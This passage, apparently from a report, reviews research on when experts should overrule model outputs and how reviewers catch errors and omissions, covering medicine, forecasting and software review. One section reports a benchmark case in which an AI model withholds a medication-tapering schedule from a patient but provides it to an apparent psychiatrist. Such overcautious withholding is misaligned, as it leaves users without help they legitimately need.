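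With real data, Alur and colleagues swap the forecasts in a random half of the pairs, count the errors, and repeat this a thousand times. They check how often the shuffled forecasts do as well as the originals. When exact matches run out, they pair nearly identical cases, which somewhat raises the risk of a false positive.

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard risk score for this decision is calculated from nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers counted an admission as justified if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within thirty days. They also counted patients who were sent home but came back within thirty days as ones the doctor should have admitted.

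| Who decides | Patients admitted | Decisions that proved correct | Share of patients needing admission who got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have made them less accurate in 42 pairs, more accurate in two, and equally accurate in the other 956. The probability of getting such a lopsided result by chance is far less than one in a thousand. If the hospital looked only at overall accuracy, it might miss this and conclude that the doctors should follow the score.

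The doctors were evidently using something the score omits. Alur and colleagues suggest that it may include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score leaves this out, and the patient's record may too, but a doctor can ask. If that suggestion is right, part of the doctors' advantage would disappear once somebody recorded the answer and gave it to an algorithm.

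The test can detect an expert's extra information, but not her greater skill at using information the model also has. Suppose a lawyer and a model read the same contract, and the lawyer reads it better. Once the full text counts as X, her better reading doesn't violate H₀, because a sufficiently good model could extract the same answer from the text. She still greatly improves on the answers of the model the firm uses. Alur and colleagues cover this case with a variant in which X is the model's own prediction. An organisation would pair cases for which the model gave the same prediction, and a positive result could then reflect either the expert's extra information or her skill.

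That variant is also more practical for language models. Exact matches can occur among patients described by nine numbers but almost never among the texts of contracts, and Alur and colleagues say their procedure doesn't scale well to inputs with so many dimensions.

The test also assumes that the expert's judgement doesn't change the outcome. If the account manager expects a client to leave and stops returning its calls, the client may leave only because she stopped. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose job is to change what happens to students. Showing that an adviser targeted help well requires a link between the adviser's actions and later results, but that link isn't enough to prove the help was well targeted.

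### When changes to a forecast help

Extra information helps only if the expert uses it well. The largest body of evidence on this predates language models and comes from companies that forecast demand for their products. Their software projects future sales from past sales, and planners then meet to adjust the figures for things the software doesn't take into account, such as a planned promotion.

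Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Judgmental adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of them. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper from the project, treats the size of an adjustment as a rough sign of how reliable the planners thought their information was, since people with doubtful information tend to make smaller adjustments. The table shows how often planners moved the forecast in the right direction. "Large" means above the median for that company and direction of adjustment.

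| Adjustment | Three manufacturers | One retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small, upward | 55% | 36% |
| Large, upward | 74% | 61% |
| Small, downward | 63% | 77% |
| Large, downward | 79% | 82% |

When the retailer's planners made small upward changes to forecasts, they chose the wrong direction more than half the time. Even when they chose the right direction, they often went too far. Their upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%, while their downward adjustments reduced it from 41% to 29%. The researchers attribute much of the difference to optimism about sales.

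The working paper also reviews laboratory experiments in which people adjusted forecasts without having any extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random variation. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor, people kept making adjustments even while a display showed that these were making their forecasts less accurate and losing them money. Adjustments usually improved accuracy when people had reliable information about a specific event that the software had left out, such as a promotion. These findings fit the reply to the broken-leg argument well, because people can use a real exception but also invent exceptions when they have none.

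A later and larger analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), is less favourable to the planners. It combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' adjustments typically improved results for only just over half of the products. It found little evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

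Experts often soften a sentence or slightly change an estimate without being able to say why. These edits are loosely comparable to small changes to a sales forecast, although an answer about a contract is seldom a number that can be slightly too high. But a reviewer who changes "ninety days" to "about three months" has no more information than the model had, and makes the answer less exact.

### Experts and machines that look at the same evidence

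Planners know about promotions that the software has no data on, so it is fairly clear what each contributes. More often, a reviewer and a model share most of their evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model. It was trained on about 250,000 X-rays to estimate the probability of various conditions, and it received only the image.

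Every radiologist worked with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's estimates, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and the X-ray with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because no definitive test exists for most of these conditions.

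The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, improved the radiologists' assessments. Seeing the AI's estimates didn't improve them on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists' estimates still moved about 18% closer to the AI's when they could see them. AI assistance improved their assessments when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain.

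Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both estimates came largely from the same image.

To see the effect of the second mistake, suppose a condition has a 50% chance of being present before anybody looks at the X-ray, and a shadow on the image raises that to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The radiologist and the AI both estimate 80% because of the shadow. If the AI has used nothing else, its estimate adds no information, and the right answer is still 80%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as a second, independent finding multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, and becomes 94% sure.

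Contract reviewers can also mistake agreement with the model for evidence that nothing is missing. If a lawyer and the model both read clause 14.2 of the original contract and answer "sixty days", their agreement is some evidence that they read the clause correctly, but it is no evidence about whether an amendment exists. A colleague who has never seen the file but remembers signing the amendment would contribute more than a third reading of the clause.

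*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. When people misjudge how much their information overlaps with the machine's, an informative recommendation can make their decisions worse. It could not harm a perfectly rational person, who would weigh it correctly.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most of the cases they studied are best handled by either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. Far more would be best handled by a radiologist with AI help if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, so the result reflects how they work now and could change with training. Experience alone may not be enough. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied software that detects blood clots in the lungs in clinical use and found that radiologists differed widely in how often they agreed with it, even after years of use.

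### Standards that nobody wrote down

Much professional work has to meet standards that no outcome can confirm, unlike the accuracy of a forecast or diagnosis. Newcomers learn these standards mostly by having their work sent back. Software is a good field in which to measure the effect of these standards, because projects have both automatic tests and people who decide what to accept.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real faults and requests from public software projects. A model proposes a change to the code, which counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined whether maintainers, the people who decide which changes become part of a project's official code, would accept such changes. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four active maintainers from three of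 the projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them.

METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate therefore scores 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

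Their reasons varied. Some changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and unstated standards matter most in these cases. Others broke unrelated code or didn't properly fix the fault, so the tests had also missed plain model errors. The mix of reasons differed between models, and METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models it tested.

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise a change after comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. If so, much of the maintainers' advantage came from information the models weren't given. Researchers could test this by giving the model the project's conventions and some examples of rejected work, then checking whether the maintainers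 accept the result. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so current models might do better even without this help.

Some of the standards are found only in conversation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that these tasks began as long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the written description, the accepted code and the tests don't always match. A test may also require details of one particular solution that aren't in the description. A model that fails such a test may have done good work, and an expert who knows the project can see that. This was rare in METR's sample, where the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change for only one of the 27 issues that the maintainers checked.

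One maintainer's rejection is weaker evidence of bad work than it seems. Maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes in the baseline, though the projects had already accepted all of them. On average they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the disagreements must have been about finishing touches. Standards may also have changed since the original decisions.

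Research is harder to judge than a software repair because part of the skill is recognising what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave AI agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work.

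The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both results. An author who has spent months on the question knows which approaches failed and which findings would interest the field. An outside reviewer with less time might have passed a tidy report with working code.

Two papers are a small sample, and authors may prefer work that resembles their own. The outcome also doesn't show which advantage the authors had. The agents may not have known the field's unstated standard for an adequate answer, in which case a page of advice about it would have let them succeed. If they would have failed even with that advice, they lacked skill, and later models may close that gap.

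### When should an expert overrule the model?

An expert has the best case for overruling the model when she can name what it lacked or misread, in terms that somebody else could check. For example, she might point to a signed amendment from two years later, or to the fact that clause 14.3 applies only if the hospital stops paying. If she can say only that ninety days sounds more usual, she has a reason to look for an amendment, but the forecasting studies suggest that she should leave the answer alone until she finds one.

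She should also check that her reason for changing the answer isn't already in the input. If the model received the amendment and took it into account, she has no reason to adjust the answer for it again.

When an expert disagrees with the model because it lacks a fact, she can usually supply the fact and run the question again. If its answer still differs from hers, the dispute is about how to interpret the material, and her greater skill has to justify changing the answer. She can support her reading of a contract by pointing to the wording. There may be no similar evidence for a forecast or a diagnosis, in which case how her accuracy has compared with the model's on similar cases is better evidence than her confidence.

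The person responsible for the work can decide its standards. If a firm's director wants to phone clients before they receive a notice, sending the notice first is wrong for that firm, however well the model drafted it. The expert should then add the director's rule to the model's instructions.

The costs of the two possible mistakes matter too. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is wrong and the expert's alternative is right, and suppose that otherwise the model is right. Let a be the cost of keeping a wrong answer and b the cost of changing a right one. Overruling is worthwhile when pa is greater than (1 − p)b, which means when

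p > b / (a + b)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, p has to exceed one half, as in the broken-leg example. But if giving the hospital too little notice would cost the catering firm £90,000, and running the canteen for an unnecessary extra month would cost £10,000, the threshold is 10%. A lawyer who thinks there is a 30% chance that an amendment exists should then advise ninety days if the notice has to go out immediately. The emergency doctors may have reasoned similarly when they admitted 86% of their patients, because sending a bleeding patient home is usually the worse mistake.

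Experts can also use the fact that one mistake is worse than another as an excuse to overrule everything the model says. The lawyer's 30% is a guess. If there is time, calling the records department to find out is better than relying on either answer.

Few experts know how often their corrections are right. They could find out by recording the model's answer, their own answer, the reason for each change and, once known, the outcome. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that adjusted forecasts became more accurate when a procedure removed their usual bias. Such a procedure needs this kind of record. Answers the expert left unchanged belong in the record too, because errors she missed won't appear in a list of changes.

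## How can a reviewer notice what an answer leaves out?

A reviewer can find an omission only by comparing the answer with an independent idea of what a complete one would contain. In the canteen example, looking up clause 14.3 is enough to reject the answer of fourteen days. But the ninety-day answer never mentions the staff representatives, and checking its sentences won't reveal that gap because none of them is wrong.

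People can find it hard to notice omissions even in subjects they know well. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams of reasons a car might not start. Each diagram had four to eight branches, including a weak battery, a defective fuel system and "all other problems". Anyone who noticed that a common cause was missing should have judged "all other problems" more likely. But both college students and experienced garage mechanics were quite insensitive to what the diagrams left out. The mechanics presumably knew the missing causes, so the diagrams seem to have kept them from thinking of them. A well-organised answer from a language model could have the same effect.

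There is also evidence that omissions aren't especially hard for people to catch compared with other mistakes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors, though they missed most of both. The case that omissions are harder to detect is stronger for automated graders than for people.

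### When the missing fact is in the source

The easiest omissions to find are facts that the model received and left out. An AI scribe, for example, drafts a medical note from a recorded consultation. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three such products, describes a patient who answered a question about allergies. The note didn't mention allergies, although the doctor was prescribing a drug. In another case, the doctor told the patient that the likely diagnosis was gastroenteritis, but the note contained no diagnosis.

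Fox and colleagues tested whether a second model could catch such gaps. They prepared clinical notes that matched the transcripts, then made flawed copies by removing, adding or altering one fact. Eight automated grader designs scored the flawed and intact notes separately. Counting ties as half, the graders ranked the flawed note below the intact one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was removed, where guessing would give 50%. *AbsenceBench* had found a similar weakness outside medicine.

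Telling the graders to look for missing information mostly made them flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. Without that instruction, yes-or-no graders flagged fewer than 10% of either the incomplete or the intact notes. With it, they flagged 40% to 42% of the incomplete notes, but also 32% of the intact ones.

Fox and colleagues got better results by having the grader first list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one appeared in the note. One version wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact notes and still caught only 36.9% of the incomplete ones. About a third of the improvement came from having a list, and the rest came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact. A person with a checklist would probably also do better to mark each item present or absent than to form an overall impression.

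The method failed when the note restated the missing fact elsewhere. For instance, an examination finding may be missing from the examination section while the summary still refers to it. A human reader could easily miss that too, because the note still seems to contain the finding.

Doctors who use AI summaries report omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten doctors gave 147 sets of comments on summaries of patients' records. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information. Their comments can't include omissions they didn't notice.

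Not every missing fact belongs in the answer. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one invented item in 50 AI drafts. Six doctors had each written notes by hand for the six cases with omissions, and in 21 of those 36 notes the doctor left out the same item as the model.

Experts also disagree about which omissions matter. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that ranks possible omissions in summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians independently judged its top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician accepted 5.64 of the ten suggestions, but both accepted only 2.84. The tool can narrow the search, but a reviewer still has to decide what the next reader needs to know.

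### Medical advice that omits an important step

A reviewer can compare a summary with its source, but advice has no source that lists everything it should contain. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built such a list for medical consultations. The 2026 version of their test has 1,100 tasks, based on 100 questions that generalist doctors sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. The team altered the questions to protect patients' identities. Each question also has ten variants with changed details that shouldn't affect the advice.

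To define a complete answer, the team asked eight language models for appropriate and inappropriate actions in each case, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. After the team merged duplicates, 4,249 actions remained, and three doctors independently rated each one from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action that scored 7 or more counts as an error of omission, and recommending one that scored 3 or less counts as an error of commission. The team classed an error as severe only when all three doctors did. The list may still have gaps, because the doctors might never have seen a useful action that none of the eight models proposed.

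The main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Because doing nothing can't involve a wrong recommendation, these are the cases in which leaving out at least one action could have caused severe harm. Every model had a lower rate of potential severe harm, so a reviewer who rejects an incomplete answer and puts nothing in its place could leave the patient worse off.

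The omission figures depend on strict marking by an automated grader, which often counted an action as omitted if the answer implied it without stating it. For example, advice to start a drug "once kidney function is known" implies a blood test, but the grader might record the test as missing. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model or a doctor may have treated as outside the question. Wu and colleagues suggest that in some of these cases the doctor would be the one making the mistake, by taking the advice as a complete plan.

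Across 1,410 judgements, the grader agreed with three doctors about as closely as the doctors agreed with each other. This makes a faulty grader an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that a useful answer must include every action on the list. The percentages are scores on selected cases, and nobody has measured how often such advice harms real patients.

Some omissions also reflect what the user asked for. Prompts that requested a complete plan raised the scores of the general models but lowered those of the clinical tools. Before concluding that a model overlooked follow-up care, a reviewer should check whether the user asked for a full plan or only the next step.

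### What doctors left out

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 generalist doctors. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored the plans with a measure that combines precision and recall, as Ask-F1 does, and gives severe errors 24 times the weight of mild ones.

Doctors scored higher when they had access to AI, but those who used it still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. In the 222 cases where they consulted GPT-5.4, they sent it an average of 1.8 messages, and those who sent more didn't produce better plans.

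One reason for the gap, according to the chat records, is that doctors often left appropriate actions out of their plans even after GPT-5.4 suggested them. Doctors also included appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 hadn't mentioned. The researchers calculated that adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the doctors' plans would have raised scores above what either the doctors or GPT-5.4 achieved.

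So a reviewer can create an omission by rewriting a more complete answer. The records don't show why the doctors dropped the suggestions. They may have disagreed with some, run short of time or thought others too obvious to write down, though the strict grader would penalise leaving out obvious suggestions heavily. A reviewer rewriting an answer could decide whether to keep each of the model's recommendations in turn, although the study didn't test this.

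### Getting a different model to review

Wu and colleagues also tested models as reviewers. In different arrangements, a model revised its own answer, revised another model's answer, or combined several answers into one. With the same final model and the same number of steps, reviewing a different model's work scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average than self-review. Teams that mixed models from different companies also did better than teams in which one company's models reviewed their own work.

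The likely reason is that models from different companies make partly different mistakes, so one can detect something that another left out. But adding a reviewer didn't always help, and the choice of final model mattered more than whether it was reviewing its own work. A weak final model can remove good advice as well as bad.

This method works better for finding a missing perspective than a missing input. A model from another company might mention the duty to consult staff, because it may have learned about labour law in training, but it can't supply an amendment that nobody gave it.

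### When the scoring guide hides the omission

Reviewers can overlook an omission because it doesn't count under their scoring guide. In one case from *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a patient has ten days' supply of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly, and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 warned the patient about stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a prescription, but declined to give a schedule for reducing the dose. It gave a schedule when the request appeared to come from a psychiatrist with a similar patient.

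Language models did nearly all of the scoring. Claude Opus 4.6 scored answers, including its own, against a doctor's list of necessary actions, while Gemini 3 Flash used a more general scoring guide. Of the 551 answers in which Claude found a harmful omission, Gemini found no harmful omission in 477 (86.6%).

Gemini seems to have applied its guide correctly. Two doctors who used the same guide on 100 answers agreed with Gemini about as closely as they agreed with each other, or more closely. The guide caps the omission score at a low value whenever an answer offers at least one workable next step. Sending the patient to an emergency department meets that condition, so the missing schedule barely counts.

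The disagreement shows that a reviewer who asks "does this give the person something useful to do?" will pass answers that a reviewer with a list of necessary actions would send back. It doesn't prove that Claude's harsher scores were right, because Gringras chose cases in which caution conflicts with helping the patient, and no published guideline supports the particular ten-day schedule in the model answer.

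### What scientists noticed about their own papers

Someone who wrote the source material has an unusually good idea of what a complete answer should contain. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists ask a system that used Mixtral, a small open model, questions about their own papers. From 68 answers, the team drew up a schema of 20 error patterns in seven categories. The categories include incorrect answers, incomplete answers, misread questions and failures to combine information from several papers.

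One question asked how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into use. The answer described one round of testing, after which 8 of the 185 microphones needed replacing. The scientist called this accurate but incomplete, because it left out the main initial test, which had produced most of the lessons for improving the array. The scientist's labels for the fault included "chronological". A model developer labelled the same case "lacks detail" and "crucial information missing", but didn't notice the problem with the sequence of tests.

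The scientist's diagnosis was more useful because it identified which part of the history to look for. However, the developer already knew from the scientist's written comments that something was missing, so the example doesn't show whether a developer who saw only the answer would have noticed.

Ten other scientists then each wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers. They first commented freely on the answers and then went through an inventory of 34 questions based on the schema. The table shows how many scientists reported each fault at each stage. The last column appears to count only new discoveries.

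| Fault in the answer | Reported without the inventory | Reported with the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Lacked lower-level details | 8 | 1 |
| Ignored a whole relevant section | 4 | 1 |
| Ignored a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Left out references | 2 | 3 |
| Invented all or part of a citation | 1 | 8 |

The inventory helped most with invented citations, which anyone can check once they think to look them up. It helped much less with omissions, perhaps because the scientists, who knew what their papers said, had already noticed the main ones. One of them worried that a reader who didn't know a paper well couldn't tell that an answer had ignored an important section.

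The inventory is promising, but the evidence is thin. The scientists always used it on a second look at the answers, so some of the extra discoveries may have come from looking again. A control group that looked twice without the inventory would have separated the two effects. The scientists also found 34 questions tiring, and newer models may make different mistakes.

A simpler check is to reread the question after reading the answer. In another of their complaints, a scientist asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics, which are components that bend light using tiny patterns. The system described the optics' properties and uses, and most of the answer was true, but it didn't explain how anyone makes them. A reviewer checking one sentence at a time could approve nearly all of it.

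### Looking for a missing perspective

The scientists had an advantage over the catering manager because the question and the source both came from their own field. The manager doesn't know that labour law is relevant to the contract, so rereading the contract won't reveal the duty to consult staff.

Before reading an answer, a reviewer can list what it should cover, which takes little time. In the canteen example, the manager might list how much notice is needed, any amendments, money owed, equipment to return, what happens to the staff, and who needs to hear first. The manager then marks each item as covered, missing or irrelevant. The manager needs no knowledge of labour law to list what happens to the staff, and that item would show that the ninety-day answer had left something out.

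Two studies indirectly support this method. Fox and colleagues' graders found more omissions when they listed the facts before checking the note, and the fault-tree experiment suggests that people think less about missing causes once they see a diagram. Neither study tested whether human reviewers catch more omissions in a model's answer if they write a list first. The list takes a few minutes, so it is probably worth writing for a notice that ends a contract but not for a routine email.

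A checklist for the subject can include things that the reviewer wouldn't think of. After one bad experience, the catering firm could add "Does anyone have to be consulted before we commit ourselves?" to its checklist for ending contracts. The ten scientists' results give this method some direct support, though mostly for finding invented citations. But reviewers may overlook whatever isn't listed, a risk described on hamel.dev. It seems sensible for reviewers to write their own list before opening the checklist. A short list of mistakes that have caused trouble is easier to use than 34 general questions.

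Neither list will help if everyone who contributed to it has the same background. The remedy is to add a reviewer from another discipline, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues provide some evidence that this works. The scientists and the developer used 49 different labels for faults in the 68 answers. Both used 20 of these labels, only the scientists used 15, and only the developer used 14. The developer paid more attention to how the system extracted information, and the scientists to scholarly quality. Some of the different labels may describe the same fault in other words, and only three people labelled the answers, so the numbers don't show how much a second discipline would add elsewhere.

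People affected by the decision can also notice what an answer leaves out. A representative of the canteen staff would probably ask about the forty jobs straight away, even without legal training. None of these studies tested how often such people find serious omissions, so the reason to involve them is what they are likely to know and care about. They have interests of their own, but that matters less when they point out an omission than when they make the final decision, because the firm can check whether the duty to consult exists, whoever raised it.

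Sometimes the firm can't show a draft to the people it affects, for instance because the decision is still confidential. The manager could then ask a colleague, or a model from a different developer, what a staff representative or an employment lawyer would object to. This is weaker, because it produces only the objections an outsider can imagine. Any legal duty mentioned in a model's answer also needs checking, because it may not exist.

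When two reviewers work separately, their lists also give a rough estimate of what both have missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. If one reviewer finds n₁ omissions, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

Suppose two employment lawyers review the same plan for closing the canteen. One finds six omissions, the other finds five, and three are on both lists. The estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3, or ten. Together the lawyers have found eight, so about two probably remain.

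The calculation assumes that each omission is equally easy to find and that one lawyer's chance of finding it doesn't depend on whether the other did. But both lawyers will notice the obvious omissions, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Pairing a lawyer with a chef could make it too high, because they would be looking for different things. And if the plan overlooks the hospital's patients, who may have nowhere else to get a hot meal, two employment lawyers could produce identical lists that don't mention this omission.

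## How often do expert reviewers catch the errors?

Two lawyers who compare lists can only estimate how many faults they both missed. Measuring a *catch rate*, the share of wrong answers that a reviewer identifies and corrects, requires knowing beforehand which answers are wrong. Researchers usually plant errors and count how many the reviewers fix. Many of these experiments come from medicine.

### Doctors and planted errors

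In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it in the simulation. Four drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average the doctors missed two thirds of these, and only one doctor dealt with all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. (This is probably the experiment that Fox and colleagues cited on omissions.)

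For each flawed draft, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error. Given the average, the four errors must have been about equally hard to catch, so one obscure error can't explain the result. In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed they were safe to use.

Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis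 was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

Only half of the cases had flawed advice, so the gap in scores on those cases was probably about twice the gap between the averages. But the comparison group had sound advice, and doctors with no advice might also have scored below 84.9%. The gap therefore includes both the harm from bad advice and the loss of good advice, so it can't be converted into a catch rate.

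Real drafts probably contain serious errors less often than the drafts in these experiments did. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts risked severe harm or death. If doctors caught only a third of those, nearly 5% of the replies sent would still be dangerous. That estimate may be too high, since doctors might notice a dangerous error more readily than a small one. Doctors also don't send most drafts as they stand. In one clinical trial of such a system, they used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

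### Why experts accept wrong answers

Researchers first described automation bias in pilots' use of their instruments. The clearest medical estimate comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

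| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced radiologists relied on their own judgment less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have made the effect larger than it would be with a product whose mistakes the radiologists had already seen. But radiologists come to trust real products in much the same way, because those products are right most of the time.

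Experts vary in how much they defer to computers. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the false reading in a quarter of cases. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and doctors in Wu and colleagues' trial left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4.

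People's tendency to do whatever takes less work may explain most of these results. Doctors let errors through because rejecting a finished draft takes effort, and they lose good advice because adding the model's suggestion to a plan they are writing from scratch takes effort too. This is a guess, since the experiments differ in many other ways. But it suggests that a firm should worry more about automation bias when the model writes the notice to the hospital than when the lawyer writes it and the model comments.

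Time pressure should make this worse, because accepting an answer takes seconds and checking one can take an hour. The doctors in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes for each case, which is probably more than a doctor with a full inbox would have. None of these experiments compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones, so they can't show how much of the problem comes from haste. A draft doesn't necessarily save time. Hu and colleagues found that doctors in one hospital system who had access to AI drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying.

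### When review makes answers worse

A reviewer can also change an answer that was right. The share of correct answers that a reviewer wrongly changes or rejects is the *false alarm rate*. Let p be the share of answers that are wrong before review, s the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. The reviewer leaves p(1 − s) of the answers wrong. If every false alarm spoils a correct answer, the reviewer also makes (1 − p)f of them wrong. The share of wrong answers after review is then:

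p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f

This is lower than p only if ps is greater than (1 − p)f, which means when

p > f / (s + f)

Take a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct answers:

| Wrong before review | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The same reviewer reduces the errors in the first set of answers and more than doubles them in the second. At an error rate of 3.2%, the reviewer adds as many errors as they remove. That rate would be 5.7% if the reviewer caught one third of the errors, as in Biro and colleagues' experiment. So as models improve, a reviewer whose skill doesn't change will eventually add more errors than they remove.

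The assumption that every false alarm spoils an answer overstates the harm. When a reviewer rewrites a correct sentence, the new one is often correct too, and sending a good answer back for another look mainly takes time. But the 2% false alarm rate may be too low. The software maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, although those rejections didn't break anything.

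The formula also counts all errors equally. If a is again the cost of keeping a wrong answer and b the cost of changing a right one, review is worthwhile when psa is greater than (1 − p)fb, ignoring the reviewer's time. In the canteen example, giving too little notice cost nine times as much as giving too much. That ratio lowers the break-even error rate for the reviewer in the table from 3.2% to about 0.4%, so a firm could reasonably keep a lawyer checking notice periods even if the model almost always got them right.

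Lowering f may be easier than raising s. A reviewer who needs a checkable reason for every change will make fewer changes on a hunch. She may also leave some real errors that she can't prove, so it is better if she can mark an answer as doubtful without changing it.

### Errors that hardly ever happen

The formula uses a fixed catch rate, but the actual rate may fall as errors become rarer. Psychologists have found that people doing visual searches, such as checking luggage X-rays for weapons, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

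None of the medical experiments compared different error rates, so they can't show whether the same thing happens when people review a model's text. Errors were also common in these experiments. Four of Biro and colleagues' 18 drafts were flawed, and half of the cases given to the misled doctors in Pakistan came with flawed advice. If the effect carries over to text, reviewers in ordinary work would catch fewer errors than those experiments suggest.

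One reason to expect at least part of it to carry over is that a reviewer who knows errors are rare should want stronger evidence before deciding she has found one. Suppose she gives each answer a suspicion score. Scores for correct answers follow a bell curve centered on 0, scores for wrong answers follow one centered on 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. She wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting missed errors and false alarms equally.

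| Share of answers that are wrong | She objects when the score is above | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 5% | 2.47 | 32% | 0.7% |

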